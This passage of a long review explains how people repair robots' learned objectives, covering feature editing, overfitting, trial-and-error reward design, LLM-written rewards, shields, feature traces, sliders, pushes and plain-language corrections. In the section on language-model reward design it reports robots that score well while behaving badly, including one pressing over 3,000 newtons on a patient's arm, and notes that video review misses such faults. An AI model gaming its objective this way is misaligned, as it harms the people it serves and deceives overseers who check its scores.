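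Sorting errors are easy to count because a message about hockey is in either the right folder or the wrong one, and a reader can usually tell which in a few seconds. After every edit, EluciDebug updated its predictions and highlighted the messages that had changed folders. A robot's path is harder to judge because it may be better in one respect and worse in another, and the owner has to see it in several situations to find out. A robot's mistake can also take it into a situation that its training never covered, as happened when the feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth, whereas sorting one message wrongly doesn't affect which message comes next.

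Editing helped most in EluciDebug when people had labelled few messages. This favours editing for robots, which usually have few examples to learn from because guiding an arm through a task takes much longer than labelling an email. But the editors made about 61 changes to their words in half an hour and could see the effect of each one immediately. A robot's owner would need a fast and accurate simulator to get nearly as much practice.

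## Why can a sensible edit make a learned system worse?

Seeing the effect of every edit gives people practice, but it also encourages them to keep editing until the mistake in front of them disappears. Suppose a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and it labels an enthusiastic review negative because the reviewer wrote "I had expected a disaster". The user removes "disaster" from the program's word list, and the program then labels the review correctly. But the word was also the best clue in thirty negative reviews that weren't on the screen, and the program now mislabels some of those.

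A model overfits when it works better on the examples it learned from than on new ones. This usually happens because an algorithm learns accidental patterns in its training data. People can also cause it by hand, through a series of edits that each look reasonable. To detect overfitting, researchers train the model on one set of examples, score it after each change on a second (the development set), and use a third (the test set) only once, at the end.

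### Keep the word or delete it?

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) first studied how people make such edits. They asked 100 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, whether each of 56 words would help a program judge film reviews. Beside each word, the workers saw ten short extracts containing it and the program's scores with and without the word. The researchers had invented the scores, and some contradicted common sense. For "amazing", the screen showed 52 with the word and 94 without it.

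Both the word and the scores influenced people's decisions, but the strength of feeling a word normally expresses had about three times the influence of the difference in scores. Workers also took longer when the two conflicted. The experiment used no real program, so it shows how members of the public choose features but not whether their choices would have helped.

The accuracy result comes from a different group of 25 university students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. They edited a real program that had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 features, each a word or a phrase of up to three words. Each person went through 56 of the most informative words and kept or deleted each one. The program retrained after every deletion, and the scores on the screen came from 100 development reviews.

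| Reviews used for scoring | F1 before editing | F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews, with scores visible to the practitioner | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews, kept back until the end | 0.774 | 0.763 |

After the edits, the program judged roughly four more reviews correctly out of every 100 in the development set. The loss on the test set could be due to chance (p = 0.230), so the experiment doesn't prove that the edits did harm. It does show that the visible score can rise by 0.04 without the program getting any better at judging new reviews. Some practitioners did finish with a better program, but its accuracy rose and fell along the way, and Wu and colleagues found nothing in those practitioners' choices that explained their success.

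The practitioners weighed meaning against score in almost the same proportions as the crowd workers did. On average, the displayed score was higher without the word for 25.8 of the 56 words. Practitioners deleted an average of 28.3 words, but only 14.2 of those were among the 25.8. Deleting 28 words at random would have included about 13 of them. Ordinary users might do no better than the practitioners, but the experiment did not test that.

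### How much has the program already learned?

Wu and colleagues tested whether the result was specific to one program by running 97,200 simulations with film reviews, tweets and spam emails, using three learning algorithms. Some simulated users followed the feeling a word expresses, some followed the score, and some followed a mixture based on the practitioners' choices. None of these approaches changed accuracy on average.

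The effect of editing depended on the amount of data. With 500 examples, divided between training and development, editing helped slightly on average. With 1,000 it had no clear effect, and with 5,000 it made the programs worse. A program trained on thousands of reviews already has good evidence about "disaster", and a person's opinion is more likely to distort what it learned than to improve it. Editing also helped in a small pilot with only five examples, but the programs performed only about as well as random guessing. In all these simulations, more data improved the final program far more than editing did.

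Correcting one misfiled document at a time, as in the "disaster" example, did no worse than the simulated users' other strategies, although Wu and colleagues had expected it to do the most damage. However, the simulated users checked each batch of changes against the development set and could discard all of it. Someone who only wants one email in the right folder may not check how the edit affects other emails.

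These results are compatible with the success of EluciDebug, whose users started with ten labelled messages and a list of ten words, and mostly added words. The practitioners started with 400 labelled reviews and thousands of features, and could only delete words. Adding a useful word to a list of ten supplies information the program lacks. Even deleting all 56 words would have removed less than 1% of the features, and the program could often have found the same information in the rest. EluciDebug also let people adjust how much a word counted, but this experiment didn't.

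A household robot is closer to EluciDebug than to the film-review program because it has little data and few features, so a single edit can change its behaviour a lot. An edit can therefore do more good or more harm than it could in the film-review program.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Editing tools usually show people what the system has learned, and people take that into account when they edit. If the software then treats their edit as independent evidence, it counts part of its own data twice. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) presents a correction for this.

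Their program predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. It learned from 500 reviews and used 824 words and short phrases as features. For each of 70 features, participants moved a slider between 0 and 1 to give the probability that the feature was relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the program's own estimates for the other.

For "best", the program's estimate was 0.89, or odds of about 8 to 1. People who saw that estimate answered 0.90 on average, which is 9 to 1. If the software treated 0.90 as new evidence, it would multiply the two odds and arrive at about 73 to 1, a probability of 0.99, although these people had barely moved the slider. The correction assumes that people combine what they see with what they know according to the rules of probability. It therefore divides their odds by the odds on the screen:

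evidence added by the person = odds in the person's answer / odds on the screen

For "best", this gives 1.1, where 1 would mean the person had added nothing. For "recommend", the program's estimate was 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, so the same calculation gives about 15. The software can then rely heavily on people's knowledge about "recommend" and very little on their agreement about "best".

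Forty-eight university students and researchers took part, and Daee and colleagues analysed the answers of 45. They tested the predictions on 4,649 reviews they had kept back. Without human input, the average squared error was 1.835. Input from people who had seen the estimates reduced it to 1.744, and applying the correction to the same answers reduced it further, to 1.705. The correction reduced the error for all 22 people in that group.

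So the double counting reduced the benefit of people's input but didn't cancel it. This was a better outcome than in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, even though the program here had learned from slightly more reviews. The two studies used different products, models and measures, but the way people gave their input may also have mattered. Here, people stated a degree of belief only once, and the software weighed it against the data instead of deleting a feature on their instructions. They also had no running score to tempt them to keep going. Wu and colleagues similarly propose treating edits as uncertain suggestions.

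*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a related idea to rewards. It treats a designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and has the robot plan cautiously in unfamiliar ones. If the coffee robot's owner set the laptop weight to 1.5, the software would treat that value as high enough for that table, but not necessarily right for every room.

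### Thirty experts and four numbers

Most people who write rewards do it by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted weights or features until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed 30 people writing rewards this way. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and most were doctoral students.

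The task was the game of hunger and thirst that Muslimani and colleagues later used, in which the creature can't eat while it is thirsty and may become thirsty at any step. The experts chose a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They could also choose the learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, tried about four sets of rewards each, and could watch what the creature learned. Food and water moved to new corners each time an expert trained a creature, and the researchers had told the experts that their rewards should work for every layout.

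When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards (83%) led to the right behaviour. When they were as far apart as possible, 14 (47%) did. So 11 experts submitted a reward that would have passed a test on the easier layout but failed on the harder one.

One expert gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, and 1 for neither. This ranks the conditions sensibly. But a hungry creature that stands by the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 at most steps without ever eating. The rules of the game allow a rough calculation of the average reward per step for each strategy:

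| Distance from water to food | Going back and forth to eat and drink | Staying at the water |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 9 steps | 0.39 | 0.45 |

On the longer route, the creature often becomes thirsty again before it reaches the food and has to turn back, so it does better by never leaving the water. The same expert had said during the session that rewarding the creature for being hungry but not thirsty would lead it to collect reward at the water.

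Booth and colleagues traced most of these failures to the habit of treating rewards as a ranking of how good each condition is. Of the 30 experts, 83% described rewards this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the creature might stay in one condition for long. Ordinary users are likely to share this habit. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Stone in which people without expertise also judged each moment by itself when they gave a learning system feedback as it acted.

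Experts in the study also fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert discarded a reward that kept the creature free of hunger for about 28 of every 200 steps during training, and submitted one that kept it free of hunger for only 0.2 of every 200 with the same algorithm.

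The 68% figure depends on a generous definition. An earlier reward counted if it won with just one of the three algorithms, by an average of at least four steps out of 200, and the experts may have been using a different algorithm at the time. The computer experiments give stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 rewards with one algorithm and ranked them by how well the creature did. When they changed how heavily the algorithm weighted later rewards, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12). A robot's owner won't choose the algorithm, but a software update could change it after the owner has finished editing.

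Software can also set the weights. In the moon-lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, a program set all eight weights from one person's judgements of 148 pairs of video clips. Landers trained with those weights touched down on the pad in 70% of attempts. That was significantly better than the results specialists got when they set the weights by hand without an agreement score, and about as good as the results they got with one.

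### When a language model does the editing

Language models can now do the trial and error themselves. A model writes a reward as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the revisions stop once the robot's success rate in a short trial reaches a set level. A person who stops editing when the visible mistake is gone follows much the same rule, and in both cases the result depends on which situations the trial included.

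*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that extra rounds of revision bring less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, more rounds alone are unlikely to add a feature that the reward is missing.

High scores didn't guarantee good behaviour either. Of 67 behaviours that simulated humanoids learned, nine earned more than 75% of the available score, and raters thought all nine looked unnatural. Two simple movements that the researchers wrote by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

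Watching the robot didn't reliably expose such problems. Two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the official scores for simple jobs such as pressing a button (0.78), but poorly for assistive tasks like scratching (0.36), where success depends on forces that a video doesn't show. An owner watching from across the room would have the same difficulty. These figures are rough because there were only two raters.

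Human feedback can still make a large difference. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model revised rewards for a racing game. All ten runs produced a valid driver with human feedback, but only three did when the language model relied on its own assessment. The others most likely failed because their drivers collided too often or spent too long off the track.

### Which tests should an edit pass?

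The first test is to run the robot again in the situation where it went wrong. It has to plan or learn again with the new objective, because a better score on old recordings doesn't show what the robot will do next. This test is necessary but easy to pass. The coffee robot would pass it by carrying the drink past someone's elbow instead of over the laptop.

The edit must work in situations that the owner didn't look at while editing, including some that the robot handled well before. If it fails in one of these and the owner edits again, that situation is no longer held back. As Daee and colleagues point out, a validation set that people use to guide their changes is effectively another training set. For the next check, the owner needs new situations or software that limits how much each check reveals about the held-back situations.

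Testing an edit in random situations is an inefficient way to find a rare fault. If an edit causes trouble in 5% of situations, 12 random trials have a 46% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance takes 59 trials. Few owners would watch 59 runs after moving a slider. A simulator could run them, but someone would still have to decide what the robot should have done in each.

Choosing situations carefully can reduce the number needed. In the game of hunger and thirst, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 recorded runs agreed closely with scores based on 1,200. They got varied behaviour by partly training creatures on different rewards. Far more can vary in a home than on a grid of 16 squares, so 12 runs may not be enough in a home.

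The situations that reveal a fault don't always look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that searches for driving situations in which a reward might go wrong and shows them to the reward's designer. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward made the self-driving car crash. In tests with a simulated designer, this search led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest.

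Some checks must also use measurements. A robot that touches people needs limits on force, and one that carries hot drinks needs a minimum distance from people, whether or not a run looks acceptable. The robot should pass all these tests again whenever its planning software changes, because the same weights may produce different behaviour.

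## What can ordinary users repair on a robot?

People can repair a robot without editing the weights in its reward function. They can tell it what it should have done, move its arm to teach it about something it doesn't measure, or adjust its movement while it works. In each case software does part of the repair, and the methods differ in how much the user must understand about the fault.

### Turning an answer into a rule

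A robot that has learned to make salad from sliced tomatoes may fail in a kitchen that has only whole ones. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) asked people without robotics training what the robot should do about such failures and turned their answers into rules called shields. A shield checks each action the robot chooses before the robot carries it out. It can replace the action with a series of others, substitute one object for another, or forbid the action. The robot then practises the task again with the shield in place and the same reward function.

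The 28 participants were crowd workers who on average rated their programming experience just below "beginner". They saw a simulated kitchen robot fail at three tasks, and a list of its actions up to each failure. For each task they wrote why the robot had failed and what general rule would prevent the failure in future. Two of the researchers judged the answers.

| Failure | Correct repair | Understood the cause | Gave a correct rule |
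|---|---|---|---|
| There is no sliced tomato for the salad | Fetch a whole tomato and chop it | 79% | 71% |
| There is no wheat flour for the cake | Use almond flour | 71% | 61% |
| The robot gets stuck on a carpet while delivering coffee | Never move onto carpet | 82% | 61% |

The gap between understanding what had happened and giving a correct rule was widest in the carpet task, where at least six of the 23 people who understood didn't give a correct rule. Some of the wrong answers were copied from the instructions, so a lack of effort may explain part of the gap. The researchers also asked everyone to build their rule from on-screen programming blocks, and even people who had written a correct answer struggled to do this.

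Correct rules helped the robot a lot. With the flour rule, it relearned the cake task in 104 practice runs on average. Without the rule, it hadn't reliably learned the task after 500. For the carpet, van Waveren and colleagues also tried editing the reward function by adding a penalty for stepping on carpet. That worked too, but it took 25% more practice runs than the shield, and the robot's progress was less steady.

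Wrong rules caused two kinds of problem. One participant's rule for the salad was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were no slices, so the second step failed and triggered the same rule again, without end. A wrong rule for the cake caused the same kind of loop. The wrong rule for the carpet is more worrying because it worked. The robot had to go one tile down, one right and one up, which eventually brought it to the delivery point in this kitchen. It learned faster and earned a higher reward with this rule than with the correct one, partly because the software counted the whole detour as a single step. An owner who tested both rules in the kitchen where the robot had failed would therefore have kept the wrong one, even though the same moves could take the robot away from its goal in a larger kitchen.

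van Waveren and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each person has a 61% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right about 70% of the time, and few households can ask five people. Comparing the wording of answers helped less than it might seem. Software that grouped similar answers put 52 of the 55 correct ones in the correct groups, but it put 11 of the 29 wrong ones there as well. A simpler check would have caught more. Only three of the wrong answers consisted of actions the robot could perform, so it could have rejected the other 26 as impossible to carry out.

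The robot in these tasks could detect that it had failed, because it was stuck or had run out of an ingredient. The coffee robot that carries a drink over the laptop still delivers it and scores well by its own objective, so nothing prompts it to ask for help. If its owner noticed the fault, shields would be a good way to correct it. A rule against carrying drinks over laptops removes route A, and a second rule against carrying them close to people removes C and leaves B. The owner doesn't have to balance the two rules against each other, as they would two weights. But the robot must be able to detect people to obey the second rule, and on a crowded table where every route passes over a laptop or close to a person, the two rules would leave it unable to move.

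### Teaching a missing feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot learns a new feature from the user when its existing features can't account for a push. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* describes how the software detects such a push, which is by calculating the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amounts. If the real push was much stronger, the person was probably trying to change something else. For example, shoving the arm away from a guest's elbow may lengthen the path by only a few centimetres, which a light touch could have done.

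The robot then prompts the person for feature traces. To teach it about the laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. They don't have to give any numbers, because each trace ends at a distance that is far enough.

A neural network learns the feature from the order of the positions in each trace. The software takes every pair of positions and assumes that the earlier one should have the higher value. For a feature f, it models the probability of that order as

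P(earlier is higher) = exp(f(earlier)) / (exp(f(earlier)) + exp(f(later)))

If the network gives a value of 3 above the laptop and 1 beside it, this probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the order of positions in the traces as probable as possible. A trace of 31 positions contains 465 pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650 comparisons, which is why so few traces are enough. Another 90 pairs, which match starts with starts and ends with ends, push the network toward giving every start the same high value and every end the same low one.

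The new feature starts with a weight of zero, which the software then updates from the original push.

The researchers first taught six features themselves on a real arm. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table or distance from a laptop, but avoiding the space between two objects took more. They also had to train each feature on either positions or orientations, because a network given both picked up accidental correlations. So someone who understood the system had to decide in advance which of the two each feature depended on.

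They then tested 12 people who had never used the method. Because of the pandemic, participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. They watched a video, practised on one feature and saw how well they had taught it. They then gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from the laptop, and distance from a person, which mattered more in front of the person than at their side. The researchers compared the resulting features with ones taught by experts and with untrained networks that gave random values. They measured the error at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

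The features people taught were much closer to the experts' than to the random ones. Their error was significantly lower than random (p < 0.001) and not significantly higher than the experts' (p = 0.096). With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real gap between users and experts, and the researchers expect there is one. The people who taught all three features better than average were more certain of their success before they saw the results, so they had some sense of how well they had done.

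The benefit of user-taught features depends on how much of the reward function they make up. When a single feature was missing, a reward function that included a user-taught version of it was more accurate than one that a neural network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the researchers built the whole reward function from user-taught features, it had no reliable advantage. In both cases, experts supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights.

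All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The experiment shows that such people can demonstrate a feature once they know what it is. It did not test whether they can work out for themselves which feature is missing. The researchers also say that some features, such as comfort, may be too vague to demonstrate.

More traces don't help if two objects, such as a cup and the laptop, stand side by side, because moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui and colleagues found that no model they tried could learn from such traces that only the laptop mattered. Their alternative, FERRET, keeps the robot's path fixed and lets the person move the objects in a virtual scene. If the person moves the laptop away and leaves the cup, the laptop must have been the problem. One of their models learned the correct feature from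 these edits. People can also change an object's properties in the virtual scene, for example to teach the robot that it must keep a cup away from the laptop only if the cup is open. The researchers produced all the traces themselves and plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

### Adjusting how the robot moves

Sometimes a robot completes its task but the user wants it done differently, such as handling a favourite mug more slowly or using less force when helping someone dress. In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) built ACORD, a system for making such changes. They tested it on a robot arm that painted along the outline of a heart or a house. While it painted, people could use one slider to adjust the brush's height, which made strokes thinner or wider, and another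 to adjust its angle.

The sliders worked because the researchers had trained the robot with them. During practice, the settings changed at random partway through each run. For each slider, a neural network estimated the setting from the matching behaviour alone, such as brush height. The robot earned more reward when the estimate was accurate, so it learned to hold the brush at a recognisably different height for each setting. The training also favoured as wide a range of heights as possible and penalised the robot whenever it stopped making progress along the outline.

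The researchers analysed results from 23 of the 24 participants. Participants rated their programming experience at 2.9 out of 10 on average, though three knew robotics well. Everyone also tried two alternatives. In one, they picked one of six fixed styles before the robot started. In the other, they steered the height and angle directly with a controller while software nudged the brush towards whichever of the six styles they seemed to want.

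| | ACORD sliders | Controller with assistance | Fixed styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they had control | 82% | 73% | 30% |
| Mental demand | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Accuracy of the traced shape | Middle | Lowest | Highest |

Before measuring accuracy, the researchers shifted and rotated each painting to fit the outline as closely as possible. ACORD's middle ranking is an average, as it did better than the controller on the heart but worse on the house. Most people (83%) preferred ACORD to the fixed styles, but they showed no clear preference between the sliders and the controller. Some disliked having to look back and forth between the screen and the robot.

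Users made one repair that nobody had asked for. In the unadjusted paintings, which used a fixed style, bristle drag shifted the paint slightly off the outline, and the robot couldn't correct this. People using the sliders or the controller covered more of the outline, probably because they could compensate as they watched, without needing to know anything about bristles.

Unlike a slider that sets a reward weight, a slider for the cup's distance from the laptop would shift the path a little with every adjustment, so the user could stop when it looked right. A weight only changes how the robot compares possible paths, which is why the coffee robot's owner saw no effect from raising the laptop weight until the robot suddenly changed route. The distance slider's meaning would also stay much the same if somebody changed the weight of another feature.

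The weight has the advantage of letting the robot make exceptions. With a laptop weight of 1.5, the robot will take a detour to avoid passing over a laptop for 0.4 m only if the detour adds less than 0.6 m. A rule to keep a fixed distance from the laptop would make it take the detour however long it was, which only some owners would want.

ACORD lets users adjust only what its designers thought of. With sliders for speed and height, the coffee robot's owner could make it carry the cup past someone's elbow more slowly, but couldn't make it keep its distance. The study had only two sliders, and the researchers warn that more might be hard to use. Adding one would also mean retraining the robot, which took about three hours on the real arm after training in simulation. Participants painted in whatever style they liked, so the experiment measured how much control they felt they had, not whether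 they could get the robot to do something specific.

### Pushing the robot

People can also correct a robot without a screen, by pushing it. Losey and colleagues tested the update rule described at the beginning with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the robot tilted the cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. One version of the robot learned from each push and replanned the rest of its path. The other gave way during the push and then returned to its original path, as most robots do.

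People pushed the learning robot for less time and with less force than the other robot, and its path came closer to the correct one. They rated the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, and the other robot 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode", which fits the sudden change of route that a weight can cause.

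In those tasks the robot had only one weight to learn. With more than one, a push can change features the person meant to leave alone, so Losey and colleagues developed the version that updates only the feature each push changes most.

A second study, with 12 people, all but one of whom had a technical background, compared updating one feature at a time with the original version. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced a significantly more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, the robot was better at keeping the correct angle but significantly worse at learning the height. One possible reason is that when a push meant to lower the cup also tilted it, the robot sometimes learned about the tilt and ignored the height. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. However,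 they didn't push any less, and the robot's paths during the task were about equally good under both versions.

In both studies, the researchers showed participants the correct path before they started, so the results test whether people can push a robot towards a known path. Even this is harder than it looks. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were used to operating robots by remote control supervised a simulated robot during its training, and tended to step in when it stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the task and the person, when judged by what the fully trained robot would later have done. *Q-OIL* concludes that a robot should treat corrections as hints.

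Newer studies have let people decide when to intervene. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes 3,585 corrections by 120 members of a university community. They supervised a robot arm whose planned movements included failures and inefficiencies, and they could stop it at any point. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from this group to study what happens before a person intervenes. They assumed that the robot's behaviour looks worse and worse to a person until they step in, and trained a model to give it lower and lower scores over that time. Software could use these scores to predict the moment of intervention to within about a second on average. The corrected path was more useful for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Both results held for people whose corrections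 weren't used to train the model.

A robot that could detect its user's growing unease might slow down or ask a question before making a mistake. But Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used their model to change what a robot does. An earlier study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), told its 60 participants that the arm was learning from them when it was following a script. Experiments like these can show when people notice a problem and how they respond, but not whether their response would have repaired the robot.

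### Knowing what went wrong and knowing why

| Repair | What the user has to know | What others supply | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule from a written answer | Why the robot failed, and a remedy that works elsewhere | The robot detects the failure and engineers write the shield | 28 with little programming experience |
| Feature traces | Which aspect of its behaviour the robot doesn't measure | Software learns the feature and sets its weight | 12, all technical |
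| Behaviour sliders | How the movement should look | Designers choose what people can adjust | 23, mostly with limited programming experience |
| Pushes | What a better path would be | Designers choose the features and software infers the weights | 10 and 12, all but one technical |

With sliders and pushes, users only have to recognise a better movement when they see it, but the designers must already have provided the right slider or feature. Written answers and feature traces can give the robot something its designers left out, but the user has to know the cause of the problem. One of the two studies with ordinary users tested the first kind of method and the other tested the second. They also measured different things, so their results can't show which kind suits ordinary users better.

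All these experiments took place online, in simulators or in laboratories. The painting study lasted about 45 minutes per person and the kitchen study 28. At home, an owner might make a dozen repairs over several months, and a new rule or feature could interfere with one they had forgotten.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* combines both kinds of input by having the robot ask for traces only after a push. The researchers think it fair to assume that someone who has just corrected the robot knows which aspect they were correcting. The experiment by Merker and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because people who had watched the robot's mistake often emphasised the wrong feature in their demonstrations. Requesting demonstrations for a named feature helped there, but a robot can't name a feature it doesn't have. The coffee robot's owner might push the cup from route C to route B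 and then, when asked for traces, teach the robot to stay away from the edge of the table.

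## Does editing in plain language remove the difficulty?

The owner of the coffee robot could skip sliders and traces by typing "keep the coffee away from people" and letting a language model change the objective. They would no longer need to know how the robot represents its objective. But they would still have to notice the fault, and the model would have to work out which part of the objective to change and by how much. Translating formal rules into plain English did not help people find faults in them. Here the model translates a person's English into a change to the robot's objective, and it can get this wrong without the person seeing the mistake.

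### From a sentence to an edit

The language model writes different things in different systems. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), it receives the positions of the objects on a table, a list of actions that two robot arms can perform and the user's request, and it returns a plan made up of actions with coordinates. In Kim and colleagues' RoboCritics, the model writes a program from ready-made commands such as moving to a point or reducing speed. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) describes a system that also produces programs. FLEX is the only one of the four that edits a reward function, which it does by adding, broadening or dropping features. Its model also writes the code that measures each feature.

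Each translation fills in details that the person left out. One SHRIMP participant setting a table asked for a cup at the upper left of a bowl and a spoon five inches from the centre of the table. The model put the cup 4 cm to the side of the bowl's centre and 18 cm further up the table, which many people would call above the bowl. It also had to choose a direction for the spoon, because the request gave none. The participant could find both choices in the plan, but only as coordinates.

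In FLEX the choices are harder to find because they are in code. The sample code that the model imitates for the robot arm measures the horizontal distance between the gripper and an object, and ignores anything more than 40 cm away. Someone who types "stay away from the laptop" hasn't chosen the 40 cm limit and wouldn't see it, since the screen in the user study showed the robot's path and a text box but not its features.

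The sample code also averages over all matching objects, so adding an object can change the robot's route. Suppose the coffee robot worked this way, with a weight of 1.5 on passing over electronics and 0.5 on closeness to a person. With only the laptop on the table, routes A, B and C have total penalties of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.45, so the robot correctly takes B. Then someone puts a phone at the far end of the table, away from all three routes. Averaging over two devices halves the penalty for passing over the laptop, A's total drops to 1.3, and the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again. The code produces the wrong route even though the owner's sentence was clear and the model interpreted it correctly.

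Plain-language edits also handle amounts poorly. If the owner asks the robot to stay even further away from the laptop, the "even further" has no effect in FLEX, because FLEX takes all its weights from demonstrations. This limitation matters for the coffee robot, since the size of its weights was half the problem.

The researchers measured how often the language model, GPT-4o, chose the wrong edit in simple navigation tasks. When they tested each operation separately, the error rate was 8.6% for adding a feature, 5.7% for broadening one and 3.8% for dropping one. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. Yet the complete system scored between 0.91 and 1 on the same kinds of task. Either later steps repaired some of the errors, or the errors didn't affect the robot's path, in which case nobody watching would have noticed them. GPT-4o dates from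 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to guess whatever the person hadn't said.

Six participants in the SHRIMP study also reported that similar prompts gave different plans. Sometimes the model had put the steps in a different order, which left an arm in a position from which it couldn't reach its target. Participants couldn't see this cause, and when a result changes for no visible reason, people can't tell whether their new wording helped.

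### Robots without an explicit reward

Many current robots have no reward function for a language model to edit. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's newest robot model. This is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

The simplest correction these robots accept is a new instruction, but its wording and timing affect whether it works. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test two learned policies, which choose a robot's next movement. When the researchers reworded familiar requests, for example by stating that the stove needed to be on instead of asking the robot to turn it on, one policy succeeded in 51% of runs and the other in 76%. When the request changed after the robot had started, the policies completed the new task in only 7% and 20% of runs, because they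 had learned to begin tasks from a fresh start, not halfway through another.

Those figures rose to 91% and 100% when the robot retraced its movements before starting again. However, it retraced them with its gripper open, so a robot holding a cup of hot coffee would drop it.

Comments about how to move worked even worse. In some runs the researchers added a small unknown error to every movement command, so the arm drifted. Without advice, one policy succeeded in 42% of these runs. When they added advice such as "push right, slightly" to its instruction, its success rate fell to 16%, and the policy moved in much the same way when the advice was reversed. After training on such advice, it succeeded in 84%. An AI model gave all the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well an owner's comments would work.

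Software can also reword the user's instructions. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a program to find instructions that a fixed policy follows better than the user's own, and to keep the user's wording in unfamiliar settings. This may improve the result, but it adds another translation step between the user and the robot.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models on unfamiliar instructions. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misinterpreted the task, for instance by taking the wrong one of several identical bowls. In about a quarter, it picked the wrong kind of object. In another 22% to 23%, it reached the right object but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. In the rest, it completed one step and abandoned the next.

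The method can correct only errors of distance and force. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds a short push to the robot's commands. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, these corrections raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 of 30 runs to all 30. Two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, failed every time with or without a correction.

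Kwon and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves, and the robot replayed the same push on later runs instead of learning from them. This could do harm. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, one replayed correction fixed five of nine failed runs but caused eight of the 41 successful ones to fail.

So the owner of such a robot can tell it what to do now or slightly change how it does it, but neither gives it a lasting preference for keeping coffee away from people. That would take further training or separate software that checks its movements against a rule.

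### What people achieved and how they rated it

Four studies from 2026 put plain-language systems in front of people. Their measured results and their users' opinions often disagree.

| System | People | Comparison | Measured result | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRIMP | 35 | Editable plan, plain plan or prompts alone | No significant difference in task success | Editable plan gave more control and was clearer than prompts alone |
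| SkillComposer | 12 | Fuller or basic language system | Better on one task, equal on one, slightly worse on one | 11 preferred the fuller system, but its scores weren't significantly higher |
| RoboCritics | 18 | With or without automatic checks | Better safety and quality scores on two of three tasks | No significant difference |
| FLEX | 12 | Three ways of editing features | FLEX did best in later tests that used people's corrections | FLEX rated significantly higher on some scales |

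Only the FLEX study involved a learned reward. In the other three, participants wrote and revised plans or programs for a job the researchers had set. Those studies show whether people can get a robot to do something they have in mind, but not whether they can repair an objective it has already learned.

### Showing the plan before the robot acts

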